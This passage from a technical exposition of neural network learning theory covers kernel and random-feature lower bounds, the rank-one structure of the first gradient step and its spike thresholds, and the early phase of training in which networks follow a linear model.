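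That bound is about the hardest of the B targets, but rotation invariance makes all targets of a given pure degree equally hard on average. Rotating the target has the same effect as rotating all the training inputs the other way, which leaves their distribution unchanged, so the kernel captures the same expected share of each target. At d = 100 and n = 1,000, a rotation-invariant kernel can capture at most about 20% of the variance of (u·x)² − 1. This target has just one unknown direction, but the kernel method in effect has to estimate about 5,000 coefficients to find it. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) proves a lower bound of this kind for every rotation-invariant kernel, sample size and ridge penalty.

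The number of neurons N limits random features in the same way that the number of samples n limits kernel methods. Ghorbani and colleagues prove their lower bound for kernels by treating the training inputs, divided by √d, as random weight vectors. With the same number of neurons, the tangent model fits polynomials one degree higher than random features because it has N·d trainable parameters instead of N. The two models fit the same polynomials when they have the same number of parameters.

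Depth does not change the thresholds, because with the usual Gaussian starting weights, the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide, fully connected network is rotation-invariant however many layers it has. In the lazy regime, such a network cannot predict x_1³ − 3x_1 better than a constant does until n is close to d³.

The 2020 theorems apply to inputs on a sphere. *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) extends the kernel lower bound to Gaussian inputs for the tangent kernels of networks whose activation is a power of its input. Changing the length of a training input only rescales the corresponding kernel function, so Gaussian inputs and their projections onto the sphere produce the same space of predictors.

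### The simulations, and an exception for the ReLU

Ghorbani and colleagues also trained these models at ordinary sizes. Their quadratic target was the sum of x_i² over the first half of the coordinates minus the sum over the second half. It has no linear part, so a model that can fit only linear functions should do no better than a constant. They fitted the second layer by least squares, using the smallest-norm solution when there were more parameters than samples, and measured the error on 1,500 new inputs.

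Random features did not beat the constant predictor at d = 20, 30, 50 or 100. On the same target, the tangent model beat it at d = 30 and 50, and its error appeared to fall to zero as n grew. On a cubic target, the sum of x_i³ − 3x_i over all coordinates, the tangent model failed as well. In both models the error rose sharply when the number of samples was close to the number of parameters.

A network of moderate width can represent the cubic target. In one experiment, each neuron pointed along a single coordinate axis and had a random length, and training only the second layer brought the error well below that of a constant predictor. The first layer was frozen, as in a random-feature model, but its directions were chosen using knowledge of the target. Random features fail on the cubic because their directions are unrelated to it.

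All these simulations used the shifted activation max(z − 0.5, 0) because the plain ReLU lacks some Hermite components. The plain ReLU is the sum of a linear function and an even function, so it has no components of odd degree above 1. A random features model with plain ReLUs and no bias terms therefore cannot fit a cubic component such as H_3(u·x), however many neurons and samples it has. The tangent part has the same limitation. Almost any nonzero shift removes it, and so do random bias terms.

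The theorems' upper bounds therefore require nonzero Hermite coefficients up to the relevant degree. The lower bounds for random features and kernels hold without this condition, so a ReLU model is at least as restricted as the table shows.

### Fitting the labels without fitting the curve

A kernel model can reach nearly zero training error while its predictions on new inputs stay linear. At a training input x_j, the prediction includes the term a_j·h(1), which contains a diagonal contribution a_j·s² that is absent at any other input. The model can therefore match each label by adjusting its prediction only near that training point.

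For n well above d log d and well below d², Ghorbani and colleagues bound the training error of kernel ridge regression by roughly (λ/(λ + s²))² times the variance of the labels. With the ReLU value s² = 0.091 and λ = 0.01, the bound is about 1% of that variance. In the same range of n, the test error is that of the best linear function for every small λ, even as λ approaches zero. So a low training error on a nonlinear target is not evidence that the kernel has learned the nonlinear part.

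### Yehudai and Shamir's exponential lower bound

In a separate line of work, Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, proved a lower bound that is exponential in d. Their inputs are Gaussian and their target is a single ReLU with a bias, max(w*·x + b*, 0). Suppose that r random features with coefficients u_1, …, u_r reach a mean squared error of at most 1/50. Then

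r·max|u_i| ≥ exp(c·d)/(200d⁴)

for some constant c > 0. Either the number of features or the largest coefficient must be exponentially large. The weight vector w* has length d³ and the bias can be as large as about 6d⁴.

The proof uses a triangle wave ψ(w·x), a sum of about 6d² ReLUs with alternating signs that rises and falls many times over the typical range of w·x. When the direction of w is random, this wave is almost uncorrelated with any fixed function of x, with an average squared correlation of order exp(−c·d). No combination of the features with moderate coefficients can then approximate the wave. If the features could approximate each ReLU well, they could also approximate the sum, so there must be at least one ReLU that they cannot approximate well.

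The bound holds for every direction of w*, with a suitable bias, when the features depend on x through random projections, as in a network of any depth with a random first layer. For arbitrary features, which include kernel functions centred on training inputs, it holds for at least one w*.

The two lower bounds concern different levels of accuracy. Dividing Yehudai and Shamir's target by d³ turns it into a ReLU with a weight vector of length 1, and the required error becomes 1/(50d⁶), or 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ at d = 100. Their theorem therefore rules out extremely accurate approximation with any sub-exponential number of features, but not an error of 0.01 on the unit-length ReLU with 10,000 or a million features. Ghorbani and colleagues' theorems cover that case and give the exact error that remains at each power of d. They also put no limit on the size of the coefficients, whereas Yehudai and Shamir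 needed one and conjectured that their bound holds without it. Ghorbani and colleagues remark that neither analysis implies the other.

Yehudai and Shamir also proved that stochastic gradient descent on a wide two-layer network competes with any polynomial of degree k. The result holds for any distribution of inputs in the unit ball, but the required width grows like d to the power 12k², which is d⁴⁸ for k = 2. For inputs on the sphere and unlimited samples, the later thresholds lower the width that random features need for k = 2 to just above d².

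### Exact error curves at the steps

The staircase of thresholds does not cover the steps, where n or N is of the same order as d^ℓ. Between the steps, El Karoui's linearisation generalises directly. *Spectrum of inner-product kernel matrices in the polynomial regime* (2022) describes this for n of order d^κ, where the kernel matrix is close to a polynomial in the inner products, of degree κ rounded down, plus a multiple of the identity. The polynomial is linear for κ = 1.5 and quadratic for κ = 2.5.

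When n is of order d^ℓ, the kernel learns only some of the degree-ℓ part. This part contains about d^ℓ/ℓ! directions, which the kernel weights equally, so fitting them from n samples is like ordinary linear regression with d^ℓ/ℓ! unknowns. Linear regression is least stable when the number of samples equals the number of unknowns, so the kernel's test error can peak near n = d^ℓ/ℓ!. For the quadratic part at d = 100, that is about n = 5,000. Whether the peak appears depends on the effective noise and the effective ridge penalty at that degree.

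Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime*, completed the picture with exact formulas for ridge regression on random features, with n and N growing as any powers of d. If R(n, N) is the test error, their results amount to the rule

R(n, N) ≈ max{R(n, ∞), R(∞, N)}.

The smaller of the number of random features and the number of samples determines the error. With d = 100 and N = 1,000 random features, even a million samples give little more than a linear fit. Ghorbani and colleagues conjectured this, and later work proved it except when the smaller number is close to a power of d, where the error drops.

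When n and N are both of order d^ℓ, the error also peaks at n = N, where the model has just enough parameters to fit every label, and the peak grows without bound as λ goes to zero. When n and N are of order d², the error curve has the same form as in the proportional limit, with n and N divided by d²/2 instead of d. In the proportional limit, the model fits only linear functions, even if n/d and N/d then go to infinity.

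The formulas assume inputs on the sphere, a positive ridge penalty and targets whose high-degree coefficients are random. Hu and colleagues conjecture that they hold for every fixed target. Others have relaxed the conditions on the inputs or sharpened the bounds. *Universality for the global spectrum of random inner-product kernel matrices* (2023) covers the eigenvalues under more general input distributions, and *Universality of Kernel Random Matrices and Kernel Regression in the Quadratic Regime* (2024) covers kernel regression at n of order d². *A general technique for approximating high-dimensional empirical kernel matrices* (2025) adds lower bounds on the bias of kernel ridge regression. The most recent curves, in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* (2025) and *Learning between the peaks* (2026), are for inputs whose variance follows a power law across directions.

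### Where Gaussian equivalence fails

Gaussian equivalence can fail when n and N are of order d², even with Gaussian inputs and untrained weights. Wen and colleagues compared two targets at d = 50 with 1,250 samples and ReLU features. The first was a single-index target with quadratic and cubic Hermite components along one direction u. The second had components of the same degrees and variances but with random coefficients, so it depended on all directions. The Gaussian model gives identical predictions for the two targets.

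Those predictions were correct in every case for the random polynomial. For the single-index target, they were correct only when both training and testing used the squared loss. They were wrong when training used the hinge loss, a standard loss for classification, or when testing measured the share of misclassified inputs.

The Gaussian model fails here because the fitted model's output is no longer close to Gaussian. In the proportional limit, the output on a new input is a sum of many small contributions, so it is nearly Gaussian. When n is of order d², the fitted model begins to learn the quadratic piece along u, and its output then contains a multiple of (u·x)² − 1. This term is far from Gaussian because it comes from the square of a single Gaussian variable. A quadratic target that involves many directions gives a sum of many squares, which is again nearly Gaussian. The failure affects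 losses that depend on the whole distribution. Squared error depends only on means and covariances, which the Gaussian model gets right, so the staircase thresholds for squared error still hold.

*Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) separates three claims that researchers often treat as one and call "universality". The claims are that performance matches that of a Gaussian model, that the output on a new input is Gaussian, and that the fitted coefficients are Gaussian. When the inputs come from a mixture of Gaussian clusters, the output may not be Gaussian, and performance predictions that assume a Gaussian output then fail.

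Wen and colleagues corrected the Gaussian model for the single-index case by keeping u·x and its square as explicit features and replacing only the remainder with Gaussian variables. They proved that the corrected model gives the right training and test errors at n and N of order d² for a broad class of losses and activations. In binary classification with single-index labels, it correctly predicts a decision boundary made of two hyperplanes and the point at which the classifier can no longer fit all the training labels, both of which the plain Gaussian model gets wrong.

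## What the first gradient step writes into the weights

A random features model cannot favour the hidden direction u because its first layer never changes, but a single gradient step on that layer is enough to make the network favour u. Ba and colleagues proved in 2022 that, in the proportional limit, one step turns the weights toward the direction of the target's linear part. They also proved that if the step is small, the network still predicts no better than the best linear function, even after its second layer is refitted.

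In their network, the second-layer weights a_i start as Gaussian variables with variance 1/N, and the entries of each w_i start with variance 1/d, so every w_i has length close to 1. Together, the small a_i and the 1/√N prefactor give the 1/N scaling. The second layer stays fixed during the first layer's step.

### Why the update has rank one

Gradient descent on half the average squared error changes neuron i by

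w_i → w_i + η a_i · (1/n) Σ_j (y_j − f(x_j)) σ′(w_i·x_j) x_j.

Under this scaling, the starting output f(x_j) is only about 1/√N, or 0.01 for 10,000 neurons, so the error y_j − f(x_j) is almost exactly the label y_j. The slope σ′(w_i·x_j) varies from sample to sample around its average over Gaussian inputs, and by Stein's lemma this average is c_1, the activation's first Hermite coefficient. Replacing the slope with its average gives

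w_i → w_i + η c_1 a_i β, with β = (1/n) Σ_j y_j x_j = Xᵀy/n,

where X holds the training inputs as rows. The vector β is the same for every neuron, and only the factor a_i differs. If c_1 is positive, neurons with positive a_i move toward β and neurons with negative a_i move away from it. In matrix form, with the weight vectors as the rows of W, the update is W_1 ≈ W_0 + η c_1 aβᵀ. It has rank one, since every row is a multiple of β.

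For a ReLU network, this approximation discards a large part of each neuron's gradient. Here c_1 = 1/2, and each neuron sums y_j x_j/n over only the half of the data where its slope is 1, which gives β/2 plus a deviation. For a ReLU target shifted to average zero, with n = d, the deviation is about three quarters as long as β/2, so the approximation describes individual neurons poorly. It works for the matrix as a whole because the deviations of different neurons are nearly perpendicular to one another, while the components along β all lie on one line and reinforce each other.

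Ba and colleagues show that the leftover's largest singular value, the most that a matrix can stretch any vector, is smaller than the full gradient's by a factor of order (log n)²/√n. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs, n and N proportional to d, a target with bounded slope, and an activation that averages to zero, has c_1 ≠ 0 and has bounded first three derivatives. The target may depend on many directions. The same kind of bound holds for the logistic loss and other losses whose derivative changes at a bounded rate. *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks after One Gradient Step* (2025) extends the rank-one result to inputs from a mixture of Gaussian clusters, where the common direction is again proportional to Xᵀy.

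### How well β estimates the linear part

The vector β is the average of y_j x_j over the samples, the simple estimate of u described earlier. Its expected value is c*_1 u, because the nonlinear part of the target is uncorrelated with x. In a finite sample, the nonlinear part still adds a random vector to β, just as label noise of the same variance would.

If the labels average to zero, the size of the random part follows from a short count. Each of the d − 1 coordinates perpendicular to u is an average of n terms, and its variance is (c*² + noise variance)/n, where c*² is the total variance of the target. Summing over the coordinates gives a squared length of about (d/n)(c*² + noise variance). The overlap between the normalised β and u therefore approaches

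cosine = |c*_1| / √(c*_1² + (d/n)(c*² + noise variance)).

Moniri and colleagues give the formula in this form, and *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (2024) derives the same expression. For noiseless labels it gives these values:

| Samples n | Linear target u·x | ReLU target, average removed | ReLU target, average kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| d/4 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
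| d | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 4d | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 16d | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Even with d/4 samples, these overlaps are far larger than the 1/√d overlap of a random direction. Theorists use the term "weak recovery" for an overlap that does not shrink to zero as d grows.

Most of the shortfall comes from chance correlations between the input coordinates, not from the curve in the target. Unlike least squares, β doesn't correct for these correlations. It is also the direction of the first gradient step in a plain linear regression that starts from zero. Even for the linear target, β reaches only 0.71, while ordinary least squares would find u exactly from n = d noiseless samples. The last column shows the effect of leaving a constant in the labels, which acts as further noise. Subtracting the average label removes it.

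When c*_1 = 0, as for the V-shaped target |z|/2 − 0.399, β consists only of noise and the cosine is zero however large n/d is. Moniri and Hassani derive the corresponding limit for a sum of several single-index functions along perpendicular directions. There β estimates one vector, the sum of the directions weighted by their linear coefficients. Directions whose linear coefficient is zero are missing from it, and the others appear only in that combination. For the earlier example x_1 + x_1x_2, the first step finds the x_1 axis and nothing about x_2.

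### When the push becomes visible as a spike

The new weight matrix is a random matrix plus a rank-one matrix. Before training, the singular values of W_0 fill a continuous band, the bulk, whose upper edge is 1 + √(N/d). The update has only one nonzero singular value,

θ = η c_1 ‖β‖, with ‖β‖² ≈ c*_1² + (d/n)(c*² + noise variance).

Ba and colleagues proved that a spike, a singular value above the bulk, appears only if θ exceeds (N/d)^(1/4). Below this threshold, no single singular vector of W_1 has an overlap with u that survives as d grows. The push is still there, but the random starting weights hide it. Above the threshold, the squared overlap between the spike's singular vector and u approaches

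cosine² · [1 − (N/d + θ²) / (θ²(θ² + 1))].

The factor cosine² is the loss from estimating u with finitely many samples, and the bracket is the loss from the random starting weights. The theorem as printed omits the noise variance from ‖β‖, although it appears in the proof. *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks* (Wang, Wu and Fan, 2024) includes it.

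The table gives the formulas' values for a ReLU network and a ReLU target, both shifted to average zero, with n = 4d, N = 2d and no noise. The bulk ends at 2.41, and the step-size threshold is η = 4.1.

| Step size η | θ | Largest singular value of W_1 | Overlap of its singular vector with u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.16 | 2.41 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.45 | 2.46 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 2.89 | 3.41 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 5.79 | 6.05 | 0.85 |

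As η grows, the overlap approaches 0.86, the cosine of β itself, because a larger step makes β easier to detect without making it a more accurate estimate.

With fewer samples, the spike appears at a smaller step size but overlaps less with the target direction. At n = d the noise makes β longer, so the threshold falls to η = 3.1, while the highest possible overlap drops to 0.65. The spike can even carry no information about the target. Moniri and Hassani simulated a target of the form H_3(u·x), which has no linear part, with d = 14,000, n = 40,000, N = 20,000 and a first step of about 20. After this step, one singular value separated from the bulk and its singular vector pointed along β, but β had no lasting overlap with u. A spike in a trained weight matrix is therefore evidence that the weights moved in a shared direction, but one has to check separately whether that direction is useful.

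In longer training, too, alignment with the target direction doesn't guarantee that the network beats the best kernel. *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) notes this about its experiments, in which raising the learning rate produced outlying singular values whose vectors aligned with that direction.

The spike also carries over to the hidden features, the N numbers that the second layer receives for each input. Ba and colleagues conjectured that Gaussian equivalence predicts the spike's position in these features and its correlation with the labels, and Wang and colleagues proved this for any fixed number of small steps. Their theorem covers features computed on new data, and it assumes that the activation and the link function both have nonzero average slope and zero average second derivative, as odd functions such as tanh do. For the spike to appear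 in these features, the push must pass a further threshold, because a finite sample of features has its own bulk. In their simulations with d = 2,048 and N = 1,024, alignment with the labels increased with the number of steps and the number of training samples.

### Steps of order 1 and steps of order √N

The update's rank-one form explains why Ba and colleagues' small and large steps differ by a factor of √N. As the network grows, the largest singular value of W_0 stays of order one, but its Frobenius norm (the root of the sum of its squared entries) grows like √N, because W_0 has N weight vectors of length 1. The update has only one nonzero singular value, θ, so its largest singular value and Frobenius norm both equal θ, which is proportional to η. A step of order 1 therefore matches W_0 in largest singular value, and a step of order √N matches it in Frobenius norm. If η shrinks to zero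 as the network grows, the test error after refitting the second layer doesn't change. If η grows faster than √N, the update becomes much larger than the starting weights and the projections w_i·x grow without bound.

With η = 2, N = 10,000 and the ReLU example at n = 4d, a typical neuron moves by about 0.006, compared with a starting length of 1. Its output on a new input becomes

σ(w_i·x + η c_1 a_i (β·x)) ≈ σ(w_i·x) + σ′(w_i·x) η c_1 a_i (β·x) + ½σ″(w_i·x) η² c_1² a_i² (β·x)².

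If we again replace the slope by its average, the middle term becomes η c_1² a_i (β·x). Every neuron receives a multiple of the same linear function β·x, with a coefficient proportional to a_i. The squares of the a_i add up to about 1, so this term does not shrink as N grows. The last term has coefficients proportional to a_i², and the squares of these add up to only about 3/N, so for η of order 1 it vanishes as N grows. A small step therefore adds one new linear feature to the network.

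When the step size η is of order √N, the linear and quadratic terms have comparable strength. Ba and colleagues proved that after one step of this size, the model can beat the best linear predictor for certain pairs of activation and target.

### The test error after small steps

To measure the effect on prediction, Ba and colleagues train the first layer for one or more gradient steps, freeze it, and fit the second layer by ridge regression on n new samples. Their main theorem for small steps is that Gaussian equivalence, which Hu and Lu had proved for untrained weights, still holds after any fixed number of steps with η of order 1, with the trained weight vectors in place of the random ones.

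The theorem has more conditions than the rank-one result. The activation must be odd, which excludes the ReLU, even a shifted one. The target must be single-index with c*_1 ≠ 0, zero average and a link function of bounded slope. The ridge penalty must be positive, and the number of steps can't grow with the size of the problem.

The equivalence holds because the weight vectors stay nearly perpendicular. The proof shows by induction that after any fixed number of steps, no neuron has moved by more than about (log N)²/√N. The updates to any two neurons share a component along β, but it adds only about 1/N to their overlap, far less than the 1/√d they have by chance. With a step size of order √N, this shared component creates overlaps of order one, and the argument fails.

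When the equivalence holds, the linear limit on random features also applies to the trained features. For a ReLU target, the error can't fall below 0.091, whatever n/d, N/d and the ridge penalty are. Dandi and colleagues, who split the gradient in the same way, conclude from this result that the spike alone doesn't take the network beyond the linear regime.

Ba and colleagues proved that the small step still lowers the test error of the refitted network for all ratios n/d and N/d and every ridge penalty, unless c_1, c*_1 or η is zero. This result has no threshold, so the error improves even when the spike is hidden in the bulk.

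The gain comes from the features responding more strongly to changes of x along u. Before training, the total squared response of the N projections w_i·x is N/d in every direction. The step raises it along u to about N/d + (η c_1 c*_1)². For a tanh network (c_1 ≈ 0.61), a ReLU target and η = 2, the increase is about 0.37. At N = 2d, the response rises from 2 to 2.37. Ridge regression shrinks strong directions less than weak ones, so it can then recover more of the linear part from the same samples. At N = 100d, the response rises from 100 to 100.37, which makes almost no difference.

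This agrees with what Ba and colleagues prove for very large widths and sample sizes. If the width grows far beyond the dimension while n/d stays fixed, the gain from the first step vanishes. They attribute this to the lower error that a very wide random features model already has, which leaves less for the step to improve. If instead the number of samples grows far beyond d at fixed N/d, the gain remains and increases with η.

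More small steps on the same data add little that is new. With the second layer frozen, the first step changes the network's output by only about η c_1² (β·x)/√N. The errors are still almost equal to the labels and the slopes have hardly moved, so the next gradient is nearly the same as the first. Wang and colleagues state the result for any fixed number of small steps, which together act like one step whose size is the sum of theirs. Moniri and Hassani extended this in 2026 to two steps on the same data whose sizes grow with N, as N^α₁ and N^α₂, as long as α₁ + α₂ is below 1/2.

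### Simulations, and where the prediction breaks down

Ba and colleagues compared the predicted errors with simulations of tanh networks at d = 512, averaged over 50 runs. With width 2d and a SoftPlus target (a smooth version of the ReLU), larger steps gave lower test errors, as the theory predicts. With a ReLU target and n = 5d, the gain was greatest at moderate widths and shrank as the network widened. In both experiments the error stayed above that of the best linear predictor.

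A third experiment trained a ReLU network on a tanh target for 50 steps with η = 0.2. The predictions matched the measured errors early in training, although the ReLU is not odd. The proof's requirement of an odd activation therefore seems unnecessary, at least in this example. The predicted curves use some quantities computed from the trained weights, so they test the equivalence itself and not a formula that needs only the ratios n/d and N/d.

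The Gaussian model's prediction failed in a longer run. Both the network and the target used ReLUs, with N = 1,024, η = 0.1 and between 2,048 and 32,768 samples. Ba and colleagues tracked how strongly the refitted network correlated with the linear and nonlinear parts of the target. The linear correlation rose first. At about 30 steps the network began to pick up the nonlinear part, and from then on the Gaussian model predicted a higher test error than the network had.

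This is consistent with the theorem, which fixes the number of steps and then lets the network grow. But the gap can be narrow at ordinary sizes. Thirty steps of 0.1 add up to 3, and for N = 1,024 the "large" scale √N is only 32. The theorem doesn't give the step at which a network of a particular width leaves the linear regime.

A separate experiment shows that the network's scaling also matters. Ba and colleagues trained the first layer of a ReLU network until the training loss reached 0.01 and measured the alignment between the kernel of its hidden features and the labels. Under their scaling, the kernel became clearly aligned with both training and test labels. When they put the network in the lazy regime by removing the factor 1/√N, they saw no such alignment.

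### Separate data and a frozen second layer

The claim about the weights concerns only W_1 and the data that produced it, so it needs no sample splitting, but the claims about test error do. If the second layer were fitted on the same samples as the first, the new feature β·x_j for a training input x_j would contain the term y_j‖x_j‖²/n, which is about (d/n)·y_j. At n = 4d, the feature would include about a quarter of the sample's own label. This term is absent for a new input, so ridge regression would give the feature too much weight. Moniri and Hassani's formulas contain the same term when two gradient steps share their data, but not when the second step uses new samples. Ba and colleagues leave the shared-data case open and compare their own setting to pretraining, where a network learns its features on one dataset and a simple predictor is fitted on another.

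Because of the sample splitting, the trained network uses 2n labels, n for the gradient step and n for the ridge regression, while the random features model it is compared with uses only n. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether the network would still have lower error after one small step if the random features model were given all 2n samples. The linear floor also applies with 2n samples, because it holds for every ratio n/d.

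Freezing the second layer is the stronger limit on how far the results apply to ordinary training. Because the a_i stay at their small random values, the network's output stays close to zero throughout the analysed steps, so every gradient is computed from nearly the full label and moves the first layer along the same β. When both layers train together, the output grows and begins to fit the linear part of the label. The errors y_j − f(x_j) then contain mostly the nonlinear part, and later gradients no longer point along β.

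## How long ordinary training keeps following a linear model

Ordinary training goes well beyond one small step, and the network's output soon moves away from zero. In *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved that a two-layer network's output stays close to that of an explicit linear model for about the first (d log d)/η steps. If the inputs vary by a similar amount in every direction, that is long enough for the linear model to finish fitting.

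### The theorem and its conditions

The network has the lazy scaling, with a prefactor of 1/√N, second-layer weights a_i = ±1, and neurons that compute σ(w_i·x/√d) with standard Gaussian starting weights. Neurons start in pairs with the same w_i and opposite a_i, so the starting output is exactly zero. Gradient descent on the full training set minimises half the mean squared error. Here η multiplies the plain gradient, so its values are not comparable with those in Ba and colleagues' scaling.

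If only the first layer trains, the linear model is

f_lin(x) = (c_1 b·x + ν b_0)/√d.

The vector b and the number b_0 start at zero and train by gradient descent with the same η. The constant ν is zero for odd activations. For the ReLU it is 0.399 when the input coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1.

The theorem requires n and N to be at least of order d^(1+α), for some fixed α between 0 and 1/4, and η to be below a small multiple of d. With d = 1,000 and α = 0.1, d^(1+α) is about 2,000. N may be far smaller than n. The inputs must be linear mixtures of independent coordinates with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The activation can be the ReLU or any smooth function with bounded first and second derivatives, and the labels can be any values between −1 and 1. Under these conditions, the average squared gap between the two outputs on the training inputs is at most a negative power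 of d. The bound for new inputs caps the gap at 1 and adds a term that shrinks as n grows.

The number of samples n can be any power of d. Kernel methods fit the quadratic part of a target once n passes d², but a network with d³ samples still follows the linear model at first because training time is the limit. Gradient descent fits each part of the target at a rate proportional to the kernel matrix's eigenvalue for that part. With plenty of samples, these eigenvalues are of order n/d for linear functions and n/d² for quadratic ones. Fitting the linear part therefore takes about d/η steps, and fitting the quadratic part would take about d²/η if the weights stayed near their starting point. With the extra factor log d, the linear fit's remaining error shrinks to a negative power of d.

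A direction in which the inputs have variance 0.01 takes 100 times as long to fit as one with variance 1. The guarantee that the linear fit finishes therefore requires the smallest variance to stay above a constant. Without this condition, the network still follows the linear model for (d log d)/η steps, but the linear model may not have finished fitting by then.

### Why the network follows the linear model

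The proof compares the network's n × n tangent-kernel matrix at the start of training with the linear model's kernel matrix, (c_1² XXᵀ + ν² 11ᵀ)/d. The largest eigenvalue of the linear model's matrix is of order n/d. Hu and colleagues show that no eigenvalue of the difference exceeds about n/d^(1+α) in absolute value, which is smaller by a factor of d^α. They first replace the average over N neurons by its expected value, which requires the condition on N. Then they expand each entry in powers of x_j·x_k/d, much as El Karoui did. The constant feature ν comes from the average of the quadratic term.

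The condition on n comes from a difference between the diagonals of the two matrices. For the ReLU, the diagonal entries are about 1/2 in the tangent-kernel matrix and 1/4 in the linear one. This difference adds about 1/4 to every eigenvalue, whatever n is. That is comparable to n/d if n is proportional to d, and negligible next to n/d if n is at least d^(1+α).

As in El Karoui's proof, bounding the sum of squared errors would not be enough. Each of the roughly n² off-diagonal errors is of order 1/d, so the square root of their sum of squares is of order n/d, as large as the linear kernel.

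The kernel must also stay close to its starting value during training. Suppose it stays within ε of the linear kernel as long as the weights are within a distance R of their starting point. Hu and colleagues show that the weights then remain within R for about R²/η steps, while the gap between the network's n predictions and the linear model's grows to at most about ηtε/√n after t steps. Setting R² = d log d and ε = n/d^(1+α) gives the (d log d)/η steps of the theorem and an average squared gap of about (log d)²/d^(2α). Ignoring constants, this average squared gap exceeds 1 at d = 1,000 for every allowed α. The bound is therefore informative only for very large d, and the evidence at ordinary sizes has to come from experiments.

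### Small moves and a full linear fit

When the weights move a total distance of √(d log d), spread over N weight vectors of length about √d, a typical neuron moves by about √(log d/N) of its own length, which is 7% for d = 100 and N = 1,000. With the 1/√N prefactor, moves this small are enough for a complete linear fit.

In Ba and colleagues' one-step setting, the weights rotate, but a predictor appears only after ridge regression refits the second layer. Hu and colleagues' network produces a linear output directly, while its weights hardly rotate. Its updates share a common direction, as in the rank-one gradient. If we scale the weights so that each neuron's weight vector starts with length 1, the weight change needed for the whole linear fit has a singular value of about |c*_1/c_1|. This ratio is 1 for a ReLU network and a ReLU target, which is below the spike threshold (N/d)^(1/4) whenever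 N exceeds d. A network can therefore finish its linear fit without a visible spike in its first-layer weights.

The theorem says nothing about training after this phase, and the weights may then move any distance.

### The feature that depends on the input's length

Training the second layer adds one feature that is not linear in x. For the ReLU, the average of max(w·x/√d, 0) over random w is 0.399‖x‖/√d, so raising all the a_i together adds a multiple of ‖x‖ to the output. For Gaussian inputs with d = 100, ‖x‖/√d differs from 1 by only about 0.07, so this feature is nearly constant and usually goes unnoticed. Other activations give a quadratic polynomial in ‖x‖/√d, except that odd activations such as tanh add no such feature.

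To show the effect of the length feature, Hu and colleagues trained a ReLU network on a target that contains it, y = ‖x‖/√d plus a ReLU of one projection. They compared the network's test loss with that of two simple models. The model that included the length feature tracked the network's loss much more closely than the purely linear model did.

The conditions are also stricter when the second layer trains with an activation whose average is not zero. The width must then be at least of order d^(2+α), and η must be below a small constant. In this case the kernel matrix has an eigenvalue of order n for the constant function, and a larger step would make training diverge in that direction.

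### Tests on synthetic data and images

In the first simulation, Hu and colleagues used Gaussian inputs with d = 50 and labeled them with the signs of a five-neuron network's output. They trained both layers of a 256-neuron network with erf activation, an odd, S-shaped function similar to tanh, on 20,000 samples. The network and the linear model had indistinguishable training and test losses for 1,000 steps, after which only the network kept improving. The two models' outputs also agreed on five test inputs, and the gap between the models shrank as d increased.

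The image experiment used 10,000 training photographs of cats and horses from CIFAR-10, averaged down from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8, so each input had 192 numbers. Two networks with four hidden layers, one fully connected and one convolutional, again had almost the same test loss as the linear model for about 1,000 steps. Hu and colleagues also split the errors on the 2,000 test images into the part that a linear function of the input could remove and the part that it could not. The networks began to reduce the second part only after those 1,000 steps.

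At full image size the agreement was also good for MNIST digits and for the fully connected network on CIFAR-10, but it ended sooner for the convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The number 1,000 depends on the step size, which Hu and colleagues kept small so that they could observe the early phase.

### The observation that the theorem explains

A year earlier, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019; the conference version lists Kalimeris first) had found linear learning in experiments and asked why it happens in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*. Two classifiers can have the same accuracy for unrelated reasons, so the researchers needed to measure how much of a network's performance a linear classifier explains.

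Let F be the network's prediction, L the linear classifier's prediction and Y the true label. The mutual information I(F;Y) is the number of bits that F reveals about Y. The conditional version I(F;Y|L) is the number of bits that F still reveals to someone who already knows L. Their measure, the performance correlation, is the difference

μ_Y(F;L) = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L).

If the network has learned nothing useful beyond the linear classifier, the last term is zero and μ equals I(F;Y).

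Nakkiran and colleagues trained convolutional networks on three image tasks and a fully connected network on one synthetic task, using plain stochastic gradient descent with a small learning rate. The synthetic labels were sign(w·x + sin(w′·x)) for perpendicular w and w′ in 100 dimensions. In every task, μ stayed close to I(F;Y) until the network performed as well as the linear classifier. It then levelled off and did not fall, even when the network went on to fit every training label. The network thus kept classifying correctly what the linear classifier got right while it learned the rest.

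The agreement is not complete. When the network caught up with the linear classifier at separating the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, μ was 80% of I(F;Y), compared with 31% for a random classifier that carries as much information about the label. Several linear classifiers do equally well on this task, and Nakkiran and colleagues chose the one that best matched the network, which tends to raise μ. They also point out that the network's decision boundary may be very complicated even though a linear classifier agrees with the network on typical inputs.

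The theorem explains this pattern in two-layer networks with squared loss. The image experiments used deeper networks and a different loss, so the theorem's mechanism is plausible there but unproven.

### Constants, easy examples and simple statistics

A network can learn a constant function before a linear one. If the activation's average is not zero, the kernel has an eigenvalue of order n for the constant function, so the network fits the average label about d times faster than the linear part. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) reports an early phase in which networks give nearly the same answer to every input. It proves that the constant answer comes first in linear networks with bias terms when the data have a certain symmetry. Convolutional networks without bias terms also went through this phase on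 MNIST digits, because the images resemble one another. Placing each class in a separate region of a larger image, which removes the correlations between classes, made the phase disappear. People who learned the same task over three days showed a similar early bias.

The order of learning also depends on whether the features change during training. George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022), in *Lazy vs hasty*, trained networks in standard and nearly linearised forms and compared them at equal training loss. On CIFAR-10, both forms learned typical images before unusual ones, but the gap was wider in the standard form. With 15% of the labels replaced by random ones, the standard network spent a larger share of its training on the correct labels before it began to memorise the wrong ones.

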